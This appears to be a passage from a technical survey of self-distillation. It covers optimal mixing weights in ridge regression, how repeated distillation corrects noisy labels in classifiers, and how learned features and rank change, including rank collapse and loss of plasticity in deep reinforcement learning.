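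When the weight ξ on the teacher's estimate is above 1, the true label gets a negative weight. If the label is 10, the teacher's estimate is 8 and ξ is 1.5, the student's target is 1.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 7, which is further from the label than the teacher's estimate is. Das and Sanghavi call this anti-learning. In the three-direction example, one round with ξ = 2 removes the weak direction entirely but keeps 74 per cent of the middle one and 97 per cent of the strong one.

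In tests on image classifiers, only a final layer was trained on top of a frozen, pretrained network, and half of the training labels were corrupted. On Caltech-256, a photograph dataset with 257 classes, the student with ResNet-34 features beat its teacher by 8.5 percentage points at ξ = 1, 10.0 at ξ = 1.5 and 8.6 at ξ = 2. With VGG-16 features, the gain was 2.0 points at ξ = 1 and peaked at 5.9 points at ξ = 3.5. On Food-101, when the wrong labels came from easily confused classes, ResNet-34 students gained about 1.9 points whether ξ was 1 or somewhat higher.

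The amount of label noise mattered more than the exact weight ξ. With clean labels, students at ξ = 1 were slightly worse than their teachers on all three data sets, by 0.04 to 0.37 points. On Caltech-256, the student beat its teacher by 2.5, 6.1 and 8.5 points when 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the labels were randomly corrupted. The main runs used the same weight decay at every noise level, so some of the gain may have come from correcting a teacher that was regularized too lightly.

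Das and Sanghavi also prove a theorem for two-class logistic regression trained with cross-entropy. It assumes that examples of one class are all equally similar to each other and unrelated to those of the other class. For a certain range of label corruption, the teacher gets only the correctly labelled examples right, while a student trained only on the teacher's soft labels gets every example right. For one regularization strength, the theorem guarantees this when between 37.5 and 46.1 per cent of the labels are corrupted. But the student is less confident than the teacher about the correctly labelled examples.

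### A formula for the best weight

In ridge regression the predictions depend linearly on the labels. A student trained on mixed targets therefore predicts exactly

(1 − ξ) × (teacher's prediction) + ξ × (pure student's prediction),

where the pure student is the one trained at ξ = 1. Its squared error is a parabola in ξ. Dang and colleagues find the lowest point at

ξ* = (R − C)/D.

Here R is the teacher's expected squared error on new data, C is the expected product of the teacher's error and the pure student's error, and D is the expected squared difference between their predictions. The best student's error is R − (R − C)²/D, which cannot exceed R.

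In the three-direction example with c = 0.1, R is 0.5228, C is 0.4783 and D is 0.02457, which gives ξ* ≈ 1.81. One round with this ξ* has an error of 0.442, lower than the best single penalty (0.455) and the best number of pure rounds (0.446).

The best weight also has a second form,

ξ* = −(c/2) × R′(c)/D,

where R′(c) is the slope of the teacher's error as its penalty increases. It follows from an identity. The change from the teacher to the pure student equals c times the rate at which the teacher's predictions change with c, so a small step towards the pure student has the same effect as a small increase in the penalty. If a larger penalty would reduce the error, R′ is negative and ξ* is positive. If the penalty is already too large, R′ is positive and ξ* is negative. The table applies this sign rule to three teachers on the same example.

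| Teacher's penalty c | Teacher's error | Error at ξ = 1 | Best ξ | Error at best ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (too light) | 0.523 | 0.458 | 1.81 | 0.442 |
| 0.35 (about right) | 0.455 | 0.515 | about 0 | 0.455 |
| 1.59 (too heavy) | 0.676 | 1.129 | −1.24 | 0.477 |

A negative weight on the teacher's prediction corrects excessive shrinkage by exaggerating the labels. At ξ = −1, the target is the label plus the difference between the label and the teacher's prediction. In the one-number example, a label of 10 and a teacher's estimate of 8 give a target of 12, which the next fit shrinks to 9.6. Weights between 0 and 1 cannot make this correction. In a simulation, Dang and colleagues compared one round at the best unrestricted weight with 20 rounds at the best fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the restriction hurt most when the teacher was over-regularized.

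The theorem needs no assumption about how the labels arise, and it covers test data that differ from the training data. It guarantees a strict improvement at every penalty where R′ is not zero. At the best penalty R′ is zero, so mixing gains nothing there. A student of a badly tuned teacher can still beat the best-tuned teacher, as the first row of the table shows. Das and Sanghavi had proved that this can happen when the signal is concentrated in the strong directions, and that for some problems it never does. Dang and colleagues give a more general test based on how sharply the teacher's error curves around its minimum. Of their four real data sets, the test predicted an overall gain on BlogFeedback and Air Quality, the only two where one appeared.

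R, C and D are unknown in practice because they refer to new data. Dang and colleagues estimate them from the training residuals, the differences between labels and predictions. The residuals underestimate error on new data because the model has already fitted the labels, so the method enlarges them by a factor that depends on how strongly the predictions respond to the labels. The estimate needs the true labels but no separate validation set or trial runs with different weights. Borup and Andersen had earlier used validation data to derive the best weight for each round. They adapted this method to ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, where it did about as well as the best fixed weight from a search. For five rounds, their method takes 11 training runs, while a search over ten weights takes 51.

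### What several tuned rounds can add

With one round, a single weight has to suit every direction. Each further round brings another adjustable weight, which gives the loop more control over the individual shares. The ideal share of a direction is

signal² / (signal² + noise variance).

In the example, the ideal shares are 0.941, 0.8 and 0, with a total error of 0.435. No method that only rescales the eigendirections can do better. Pareek and colleagues prove that tuned self-distillation reaches this minimum error in r rounds if the inputs have r independent directions and no two of their eigenvalues are equal.

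Three rounds are enough for the example, but with c = 0.1 they need weights of about −0.70, −2.95 and 46.4, and they reduce the error only from 0.442 to 0.435. Weights this large magnify any mistake in the estimates used to choose them. Pareek and colleagues find that the weights grow as the eigenvalues move closer together, because the loop then has to treat directions whose eigenvalues are nearly equal differently.

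The gain can be much larger when the signal lies in one direction and many other directions of similar strength contain only noise. Ridge regression can't keep the first and discard the rest, because its shrinkage depends only on the eigenvalues. Pareek and colleagues construct problems of this kind where the excess risk (the expected error in recovering the true pattern) of ridge regression is about r times that of r tuned rounds of self-distillation. Since r can equal the number of input dimensions, they claim that repeated self-distillation can cut the error by a factor as large as the dimension. In simulations with 100 dimensions, the advantage over ridge grew in proportion to r.

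Running r rounds also provably beats a single tuned round by a factor proportional to r, but the constant in this bound is below 1/2,000. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage over one round only when the data have thousands of independent directions, although the actual advantage may appear with far fewer.

These gains depend on two conditions. The eigenvalues must differ, because otherwise every direction shrinks equally whatever the weights are. The true coefficients must also lie mostly along one eigendirection, though it need not be the strongest. If the coefficients are equally large along every eigendirection, the ideal shares are exactly those of a ridge fit with the right penalty, and more rounds cannot improve on that fit.

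Pareek and colleagues tried the method on three data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning benchmarks. For one round, the error is a parabola in ξ, so they trained students at ξ = −1, 0 and 1, measured their errors on validation data and calculated the parabola's minimum. Two rounds need six such measurements for each penalty. The table gives the mean squared errors on test data.

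| Data set | Tuned ridge | One tuned round | Two tuned rounds | Weights in the two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Quality | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.06 | −0.9, −16.2 |
| Airfoil | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.19 | −1.8, −7.8 |
| Appliance energy | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | −2.4, −2.3 |

The largest fall, 47 per cent, was on Air Quality, and nearly all of it came from the second round. The best penalty for the two-round loop was ten times the best ridge penalty, so the loop started from an over-regularized teacher and used negative weights to restore what the penalty had removed. The results also fit the theory's condition on the signal. About 80 per cent of the estimated signal lay along one eigendirection on the two data sets that improved, against at most 35 per cent on the third.

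### Why the tuned loop does not end in underfitting

Pareek and colleagues conclude that more rounds always help if the weights are right. Mobahi and colleagues proved that more rounds eventually destroy the fit, but their proof applies to loops that keep ξ at 1, so both results are correct. Once such a loop has shrunk its predictions too far, the sign rule gives a negative weight, but with ξ still at 1 the loop shrinks them again.

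Pareek and colleagues mix the original labels into every round and choose all the mixing weights together. With this setup, adding a round cannot raise the lowest achievable error. For example, a three-round loop can match any two-round loop by setting ξ = 0 in its first round, which reproduces the teacher.

Dang and colleagues choose one weight at a time, and their guarantee that the error never rises depends on each round mixing the latest predictions with the previous round's mixed targets, not with the original labels. At ξ = 0 the student then trains on the same targets as its teacher and reproduces it, so the best weight can't do worse. If each round goes back to the original labels instead, ξ = 0 reproduces the first teacher, and there may be no weight that reproduces the latest model. They show a case in which the second such round had a higher error than the first, even with the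 best available weight.

Both guarantees concern the weights that minimize the real error, but in practice the loop has to estimate those weights. The slight rise from 0.62 to 0.63 on the appliance data shows that tuned weights can fail to minimize it. The estimates also require true labels, either in a validation set or in the training residuals. Agreement between student and teacher can't replace those labels, because in the pure loop with a fixed penalty, the two models agree more closely as both underfit. Their predictions in any direction differ by (1 − a) times the teacher's prediction in that direction, so the difference shrinks towards zero along with the predictions.

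## How classifiers average labels over similar examples

A classifier can shrink its probabilities and still be right, because only the top-ranked class counts as its answer, whereas a regression model's error grows when it shrinks its predictions too far. Jeong and Chung (2024) worked out how repeated self-distillation affects that ranking in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, published in 2025 as *Rethinking Self-Distillation*. They extended Das and Sanghavi's two-class analysis to any number of classes. In their account, each fit blends an example's label with the labels of examples that have similar features.

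The features are the numbers that a pretrained network computes from an image. The network stays frozen, and each round trains only a final layer, which gives every class a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. The teacher trains on the given labels, some of which are wrong, and each student trains only on its predecessor's soft labels. Every class has the same number of images, and every label occurs equally often.

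### Two assumptions about features and softmax

Jeong and Chung assume that two examples have similarity u if they share a true class and a lower similarity v if they don't. On CIFAR-100, with features from a 34-layer network, they measured an average similarity of 0.54 within classes (standard deviation 0.12) and 0.45 between classes (standard deviation 0.11). The averages differ in the right direction, but by less than either standard deviation, so an unusual cat may well resemble some dogs more than it resembles other cats. The assumption also makes the task much easier, and *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* notes that the two-class version of the assumption guarantees that a perfect classifier exists.

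The analysis also replaces softmax with a linear approximation. With K classes and scores that sum to zero, each probability becomes (1 + score)/K. This works when the scores are close to zero but fails for confident models. With ten classes, a score of 2 for one class and −2/9 for each of the others gives the leading class a probability of 0.51 under softmax but 0.30 under the approximation. A score below −1 gives a negative probability. In a ten-class simulation, the approximation error became negligible above about 10,000 examples.

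### Why class structure stands out and then fades

Under both assumptions, a model's output for a training example after t fits, counting the teacher's fit as the first, is

pᵗ × (its own label) + (qᵗ − pᵗ) × (the average label in its true class) + (1 − qᵗ) × (an even split over all classes).

Both p and q are shrinkage factors of the form d/(d + c), where d is an eigenvalue. For p, d is 1 − u and corresponds to patterns that distinguish examples of the same class. For q, d is 1 − u + n(u − v), where n is the number of examples per class, and corresponds to patterns that distinguish whole classes. Both factors are below 1, and q is larger than p because the n examples in each class add n(u − v) to its eigenvalue.

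Suppose there are ten classes of ten examples each, with u = 0.6, v = 0.28 and c = 0.4. Then p = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and q = 3.6/4 = 0.9. Six of the ten cats are labeled "cat", three "dog" and one "fox". The last two columns are for a cat labeled "dog".

| Fit | Weight on own label | Weight on class average | Weight on even split | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
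| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.630 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.560 | 0.190 | 0.437 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.604 | 0.271 | 0.333 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.594 | 0.344 | 0.275 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.348 | 0.651 | 0.170 | 0.274 |

The weight on the class average rises at first because pᵗ falls much faster than qᵗ. Once pᵗ is close to zero, that weight shrinks with qᵗ, and the predictions for every input move towards the same even split. The probabilities in the early fits are too far from even for the linear approximation of the softmax to be accurate, so a real network's outputs would differ from these figures. But when Jeong and Chung solved a similar example with the exact softmax, the accuracy closely matched the formula's.

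### How averaging corrects wrong labels

By the third fit, which is the second round of self-distillation, the mislabelled cat has "cat" as its top class. Its own label still favours "dog", but the other cats' labels now outweigh it. Write m for the share of correct labels in a class minus the share of the most common wrong label, which is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 here. All mislabelled examples in the class come out right when

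m > 1/((q/p)ᵗ − 1).

Jeong and Chung prove that if this holds in every class, the model reaches 100 per cent accuracy in the limit of unlimited data. The number of fits must therefore exceed

ln(1 + 1/m) / ln(q/p).

With q/p = 1.8, a margin of 0.3 takes three fits, 0.1 takes five and 0.02 takes seven. Correct labels can be in the minority. If 90 per cent of the labels in a 100-class problem are wrong but the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the correct label still leads each wrong one by about 0.09, and five fits are enough.

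A heavier penalty can correct some mislabelled examples without self-distillation. Raising c from 0.4 to 4 would correct the mislabelled cat in a single fit. But, as in regression, a single fit cannot raise q/p above the ratio of the two eigenvalues, which is 9 here, so correcting classes with a margin below 0.125 takes repeated fits.

Jeong and Chung tested the prediction on CIFAR-100 with most of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. They chose a penalty that put q/p near 2, because much larger or smaller ratios make the effect hard to see. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

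| Model | 70% wrong | 75% wrong | 80% wrong | 85% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.17 | 47.65 | 42.74 | 35.31 |
| One round | 52.88 | 49.96 | 44.76 | 38.32 |
| Three rounds | 52.71 | 50.34 | 45.25 | 38.42 |
| Student trained on the top two labels | 52.03 | 50.38 | 47.46 | 42.20 |

Self-distillation helped at every noise level, but most of the gain came in the first round. Later changes were about as large as the variation between runs. Accuracy stayed far from 100 per cent, as expected when similarity depends on more than class.

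Averaging can also lower accuracy when a wrong label is more common than the correct one. In a test on CIFAR-10, 85 per cent of the labels were wrong, and one wrong label in each class was twice as common as each of the others. As a result, 15 per cent of each class had the correct label and 17 per cent had the most common wrong one. Accuracy fell from the teacher's 24.4 per cent to 22.0 per cent after one round of self-distillation and 21.9 per cent after three.

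### Training on the teacher's top two labels

The last row of the CIFAR-100 table comes from a shortcut that takes one round of distillation. For each example, Jeong and Chung keep the teacher's two highest-ranked classes, give each a weight of one half and discard the rest. They prove that a student trained on these labels reaches full accuracy whenever m is above zero.

For example, after the teacher is fitted, the correctly labelled cats have the pair "cat" and "dog". The three cats labelled "dog" have the same pair in reverse order, and the one labelled "fox" has "fox" and "cat". Every pair includes "cat", so the average weight of "cat" in the class is 0.5, against 0.45 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". The student gives the cats labelled "dog" a probability of 0.46 for "cat" and 0.44 for "dog", so it classifies them correctly by a narrow margin.

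On CIFAR-100, the shortcut was clearly better than three rounds of distillation at the two highest noise levels but slightly worse at 70 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with 70 per cent wrong labels, where each class had one especially common wrong label, it scored 62.7 per cent, below the teacher's 65.0 per cent. Keeping only the top two classes is harmful if the true class ranks third.

### Whether shrinking probabilities can change the answer

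For balanced data, Jeong and Chung's formula does not support their claim that many rounds lead to worse performance. They reason that eventually only the pattern shared by all inputs remains, but the even split adds the same amount to every class, so it cannot change which class has the highest probability. The condition for full accuracy also becomes easier to meet with every fit. At the thirtieth fit, the mislabelled cat still has a slightly higher probability for the correct label, "cat" (0.121), than for "dog" (0.108).

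Something else has to reverse the ranking, which is easier when the lead is small. For example, if training stops a little early and leaves errors of about 0.01 in each probability, those errors hardly matter at the third fit but could change the answer at the thirtieth.

Uneven label frequencies can change the model's predictions even without randomness. When some labels are more common than others, the formula gains the term (rᵗ − qᵗ) times the average label over the whole data set, where r is the shrinkage factor of the pattern shared by all inputs. In the example r is 0.9875, so this pattern shrinks more slowly than the class patterns. If "dog" makes up 16 per cent of all labels and "cat" 8 per cent, while the labels on the ten cats stay the same, the model predicts "cat" for all ten pictures through the sixteenth fit and "dog" from the seventeenth.

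### Classes that overlap

Random similarities between examples play no part in Jeong and Chung's model, but they matter a great deal in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025). In that paper, each of two classes is a cloud of points around its own centre, the clouds overlap, and a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random. The model is a linear classifier with a penalty tuned separately for every round. The formulas come from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous here, but they agreed well with simulations.

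Takanami and colleagues tested whether the gains depend on soft labels. With no flipped labels, one round of self-distillation lowered the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noisy labels and plenty of data, hard pseudo-labels, which keep only the teacher's top class, did almost as well as soft ones. Soft labels had a clearer advantage when data were scarce or noise was low, but the gains in those cases were small. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from removing label noise, and much less from the information in the teacher's smaller probabilities.

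In the cat example, every cat still has its given label as its top class after the teacher's fit with c = 0.4. A student trained on hard labels would therefore train on the same labels as the teacher and reproduce the teacher in every round. Soft labels preserve the partial movement towards "cat", so it can build up over the rounds. Hard labels work only if the teacher has already reversed some of the errors, which is more likely with a heavier penalty.

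The benefit of repeated rounds depended on the amount of data. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped and more than about ten examples per input dimension, three rounds brought the error close to that of a model trained on clean labels. With fewer than about 0.2 examples per dimension, even ten rounds helped little. The largest improvement came between these two amounts, where the teacher is good enough to correct labels but still has room to improve. On CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs, also with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, one round improved performance by about 5 per cent with a medium amount of data and hardly at all with a large amount.

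Too many rounds can reduce this classifier to guessing. Takanami and colleagues derive this result for balanced classes and extremely strong penalties. If the class centres lie at distance 1 from their midpoint and the points scatter with variance Δ in each direction, the error tends to 50 per cent whenever there are fewer than Δ² examples per dimension. With such strong penalties, each fit multiplies the classifier's weights by the same matrix, computed from the inputs, so repeated distillation amounts to power iteration and converges on the direction in which the inputs vary most. When the examples are few and noisy, that direction is a chance pattern unrelated to the classes. The signal peaks within the first few rounds, and stopping there did nearly as well as tuning every round.

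When classes are unequal in size, a strong penalty also makes the model put most inputs in one class. The penalty shrinks the weights that respond to the input but not the bias, a constant added to every score, so the bias becomes too large relative to the weights. Fixing the bias at the first model's value largely solved this.

### Soft labels as example-specific smoothing

Label smoothing, an older method, makes training targets less extreme by mixing each plain label with an even split over the classes, in the same proportion for all examples. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, interpret self-distillation as a form of label smoothing in which the teacher's prediction determines the smoothing for each example. The prediction serves as a prior, an initial estimate of the example's class probabilities, which the student combines with the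 observed label. As the teacher's temperature rises without limit, its predictions approach an even split and the method becomes ordinary label smoothing.

Jeong and Chung's formula contains both kinds of smoothing. The even split is ordinary label smoothing, and under it a wrong label keeps the highest probability in the target. Only the class average, which depends on the example's neighbours, can give another class the highest probability. The prior interpretation explains why soft targets regularize a model, but not where the teacher's information about a particular example comes from. Averaging explains this, at least for frozen features.

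Zhang and Sabuncu also found that gains over several generations are partly associated with growing diversity in the teacher's predictions. The averaging formula gives a similar pattern for confidence in the given labels. The teacher assigns a probability of 0.75 to the given label for the cats labelled "cat" and 0.55 for the one labelled "fox". The difference is proportional to qᵗ − pᵗ, so it grows from 0.20 to 0.28 and then 0.30 over the next two fits before declining. Zhang and Sabuncu call repeated self-distillation an inefficient way to get a flatter and more varied prior.

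### When averaging erases a correct label

Suppose that nine dogs and one wolf have nearly identical features, and all ten labels are correct. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 as before, the teacher gives the wolf's picture a probability of 0.55 for "wolf" and 0.37 for "dog". After one round of self-distillation, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.52, so the model now misclassifies the wolf as a dog. The arithmetic would be the same if the wolf were a dog mislabeled "wolf". The wolf's label stops being the most probable one a round sooner than the cat's wrong label did, because a larger share of the similar examples have a different label.

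If the features separated wolves from dogs, the model would average the wolf's label with those of other wolves, and the wolf would keep its label. Mixing the given labels into each round's training targets also helps, but it preserves labelling mistakes too. With a weight of ξ = 0.3 on the teacher's outputs, the top prediction after any number of rounds is still "wolf" for the wolf and "dog" for the mislabelled cat.

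*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* proves an extreme version for two classes. If more than half of the labels in each class are wrong, averaging replaces the correct labels with wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 0 per cent in the limit of unlimited data. Combining two successive students, with a weight above 1 on the later one, can then raise accuracy to 100 per cent. The later student is less confident in its wrong answers, and exaggerating that drop in confidence reverses those answers. If most labels were right, the same exaggeration could reverse correct answers, so choosing the weight requires some true labels, as it does in ridge regression.

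## What happens to learned features and to the capacity to learn

A network's features are the properties of the input that its internal layers respond to. In the theory so far, self-distillation cannot change whether these features separate wolves from dogs, because Mobahi and colleagues keep the kernel fixed, and Jeong and Chung freeze every layer except the last. Ordinary self-distillation trains all of the student's layers, so each student develops its own features and may find one that its teacher missed or lose one that its teacher had.

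### Three meanings of capacity

People who claim that repeated training reduces a network's capacity may mean any of three things by "capacity". The first is the complexity of the function the network currently computes, which the regression theory measures by the effective number of basis functions. The second is the effective rank of the network's representations, which is the number of directions that carry most of the variation in its internal features. The third is the network's ability to learn new targets, starting from its current weights.

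*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) gives an example of two networks that compute the same very simple function but differ in their features and capacity to learn. Both output zero for every input. In one, only the weights of the final layer are zero, so the network can still have varied features, and changing its last layer is enough to learn something new. In the other, all the hidden units are stuck at zero, so the network has no active features, and gradient descent can hardly change it because stuck units pass on no training signal.

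### How to measure features and their drift

To calculate effective rank, researchers run a set of inputs through the network and record the outputs of its last hidden layer as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly the features extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the effective rank as the smallest k for which

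(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (sum of all σ) ≥ 0.99.

*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) uses a different definition, which divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, treats the results as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy. For singular values of 8, 1, 0.95 and 0.05, Kumar and colleagues' definition gives 3 and the entropy version gives about 1.9. Neither result changes if all the features shrink by the same factor. Lyle and colleagues therefore count the singular values above a fixed cutoff, after adjusting for the number of inputs, so that their measure falls to zero when the features shrink to zero.

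Effective rank gives the number of directions in use but does not identify the features. To test whether the features encode a specific property of the input, researchers freeze them and train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict that property. If a linear probe for "wolf" works on the teacher's features but fails on the student's, the student has lost that information or stores it in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

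Feature drift is the change across rounds in what the representations encode. A common way to compare two networks is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which, as *MIPIC* (2026) explains, compares the similarities between pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other. Let X and Y be the two feature matrices, with the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

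where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 when the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

A student can lose a feature and still have high CKA with its teacher. Suppose the teacher has two uncorrelated features with variances of 10 and 1, and the student keeps only the stronger one. The CKA between them is still 0.995, although the effective rank has fallen from 2 to 1. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) warns that two layers with high CKA can encode different features, and that related features can give low CKA.

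The score also requires both sets of features to come from the same inputs in the same order. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examined comparisons that didn't meet this requirement and found that one network's score was 3.44 times another's. Most of the gap came from a difference in effective rank. When each score was taken relative to the score that random pairing would produce, the ratio fell to 1.14.

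### How a round can add features

The clearest argument that self-distillation can enrich a network's features is Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory. It assumes that several features can each identify a class. A car, for example, is recognizable by its wheels or its headlights, and a cat by its ears or its eyes. Suppose 80 per cent of the pictures show both features of their class and the rest show only one. Many pictures also contain a faint trace of the other class, such as headlights that look a little like cat's eyes.

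A network trained on plain labels quickly learns one feature for each class, and its random starting weights largely determine which one. That feature is enough to classify 90 per cent of the training pictures. These pictures then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so little pushes the network to learn the second feature. It memorizes the remaining 10 per cent using irrelevant details and reaches 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but only 90 per cent on new pictures.

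The teacher's soft labels reflect the features it has learned. A teacher that recognizes cats by their eyes gives a small "cat" probability to a car with eye-like headlights. A student that recognizes cats only by their ears cannot reproduce this probability until it learns to detect the eyes too. It then has both features, one from its own random initialization and one from the teacher.

Each network finds about half of all the features, so two independent networks together find about three quarters. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the student's error falls accordingly, from about half the share of single-feature pictures to at most 0.26 of that share. In the example, the error falls from 10 per cent to about 5. The proof covers a two-layer convolutional network with many classes. The student trains first on the true labels, from which it learns features of its own, and then on the teacher's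 outputs. The proof does not cover born-again training without the true labels.

The theorem also covers only one round. If every later student found its own features independently and then learned all of its teacher's, the share of missing features would keep halving, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The gains would halve too and soon be hard to detect. For example, Pham and colleagues measured a first-round gain of 0.23 points on CIFAR-10, so the second round should have added only about 0.12, no more than the typical variation between their runs.

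Without heavy distortion of the training images, however, accuracy fell in the second round in all six of Pham and colleagues' settings, by 0.03 to 0.24 points. They also found that student and teacher outputs on test images became more alike with every round, which suggests that later students added less and less that was new.

The theory is better at explaining why self-distillation helps ordinary networks but seldom helps models with fixed features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, all six ordinary networks improved on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The accuracy of one 34-layer network, for example, rose from 71.66 to 73.14 per cent on CIFAR-100. Of nine kernel models built from the fixed features of randomly initialized networks, three improved on CIFAR-10, and none of the four tested on CIFAR-100 did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the kernel models, because their baseline was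 the best of ten runs while the networks' baseline was an average.

Soft labels can transmit features. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained students on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images that their teacher had used. Students trained on hard labels reached 35.4 per cent accuracy, while students of the same design trained on the teacher's outputs reached about 60.8 per cent. The distilled students' features were also more similar to the teacher's, as measured by CKA, even though the students were trained only on its outputs.

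Distillation may also discard rare features. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, compared 20 small networks trained with distillation on CIFAR-100 with 20 trained on labels alone. They grouped correlated features across the networks and counted how many were active for each image. The students averaged about 60 and the label-trained networks 71, and the difference was mainly in features that only a few images activated. Kang and Kim interpret this reduction as useful regularization, but a rare feature may be the only one that identifies a rare case.

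Their count is limited evidence about self-distillation because the teachers were much larger than the students and there was only one round of distillation. The count also includes every feature that any of the 20 networks used for an image, so it would fall if the students became more similar to one another, even if each used as many features as before.

### Networks trained on their own value estimates

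Deep reinforcement learning provided early evidence that features can degrade when a network trains on its own predictions. In deep Q-learning, a network learns to predict the total reward an agent, such as a program playing a video game, will collect after a given action. Later rewards count for less. The true total is unknown during training, so the target is the reward just received plus the discounted value that an earlier copy of the network predicts for the next situation. If the reward is 1, the predicted value is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Using the network's own predictions this way is called bootstrapping.

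Kumar and colleagues adapted Mobahi and colleagues' kernel argument to these targets. The difference is that the rewards enter every new target at full strength. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that moving from one situation to the next does not mix the patterns, and that fitting and discounting together keep a share s of a pattern. After k further rounds, the accumulated pattern is

1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ

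times as strong as in the rewards alone. With s = 0.9 for a strong pattern and 0.5 for a weak one, the ratio between them rises from 1 towards 5 and stops there. In pure self-distillation with the same shares, the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.8 every round without limit. The rewards therefore act as an anchor, much like true labels that stay in the training mixture.

For kernel models, Kumar and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, the effective rank of the matrix that turns rewards into predicted values generally falls, though it can rise between some rounds. A kernel model's features cannot change, so the researchers also studied a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear units. As the value estimates settle, each target comes close to the network's previous prediction, so the loop starts to resemble self-distillation. They prove that the rank of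 the features then falls from one fit to the next. However, the proof assumes that training minimizes the error plus a penalty on effective rank, an assumption that already contains much of the conclusion.

Their measurements are more persuasive. On Atari games with a fixed set of recorded play, effective rank rose or held steady at first and then dropped, often leaving only 20 to 100 of 512 directions active. Four times as much data did not prevent the drop. On a small grid world, rank collapsed even when every fit started from new random weights, so features inherited through the weights could not be the whole cause. Rank did not collapse when the network learned from the total rewards the agent collected, without bootstrapping.

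The agents generally played worse as rank fell. On the grid world, where the correct values were known, a linear fit from the network's features to those values also became less accurate. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the largest and smallest squared singular values. With recorded data, the penalty improved a standard algorithm, DQN, on all 16 Atari games they tested, with a median gain of 74.5 per cent. But when DQN collected its own data, the penalty reduced median performance by 11.5 per cent.

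Later work weakened the evidence for a link between rank and performance. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) reproduced the correlation on Atari with one algorithm and a narrow range of settings, but it disappeared and almost reversed when they tested more models and a wider range of settings. Some changes, such as a different activation function, could raise rank without improving play. They also concluded that bootstrapping alone does not explain the collapse in rank. Kumar and colleagues found that removing bootstrapping prevented collapse, which is compatible with this conclusion because bootstrapping may be necessary for collapse but not sufficient.

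Gulcehre and colleagues found that rank also drops early in training, when the network learns simple behaviour that needs few features. Low rank can therefore occur in a healthy network as well as in one that later degrades. However, the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that extremely low rank reliably identifies underfitting agents at the end of training. It was still unclear how rank collapse is causally related to dead units, which no longer respond to any input.

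### Losing and restoring the ability to learn

Lyle and colleagues directly measured networks' ability to learn. They trained a network to match the outputs of a randomly initialized network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, then replaced the target with a new random network and continued training from the existing weights. After 30 targets, most networks fitted new targets less well within the same number of training steps. The smallest networks deteriorated most, while networks with about a million parameters became better at fitting new targets.

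The loss of capacity was smaller in real agents. Lyle and colleagues took snapshots of three kinds of Atari agent during training and trained each snapshot for 50,000 steps to fit a random function. In most games, later snapshots did modestly worse. In games with few rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, the features of some agents also collapsed. One agent learned a version of Pong with fewer rewards only after its feature rank had recovered, but in other cases high rank did not guarantee progress.

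One remedy for capacity loss, Initial Feature Regularization, gives the network extra outputs and trains them to keep the values they had at the start of training. This anchors the features, and the method greatly improved play in Montezuma's Revenge.

Self-distillation is a milder test of a network's capacity to learn than a sequence of unrelated random targets, because each student learns something close to what its teacher already computes. The risk of losing that capacity also depends on the student's starting weights, since a student inherits its teacher's dead units and degraded features only if it starts from the teacher's weights rather than new random ones.

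Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that starting afresh can repair a network. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes through the data. For the first 1,000 they used altered data, such as images with wrong labels that they gradually corrected, and for the rest they used the normal data. The network ended with almost the usual accuracy on its training images but noticeably lower accuracy on new ones, so the early training on altered data had done lasting damage.

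Igl and colleagues then trained a new network only on the damaged network's top predictions for the training images, without the true labels. The new network reached the test accuracy of a normally trained one. The teacher's top predictions on those images were nearly all correct, so the student learned from almost perfect labels without inheriting the damaged features. A student that started with a copy of the teacher's weights would already have matched those predictions, so training on them would have changed it little.

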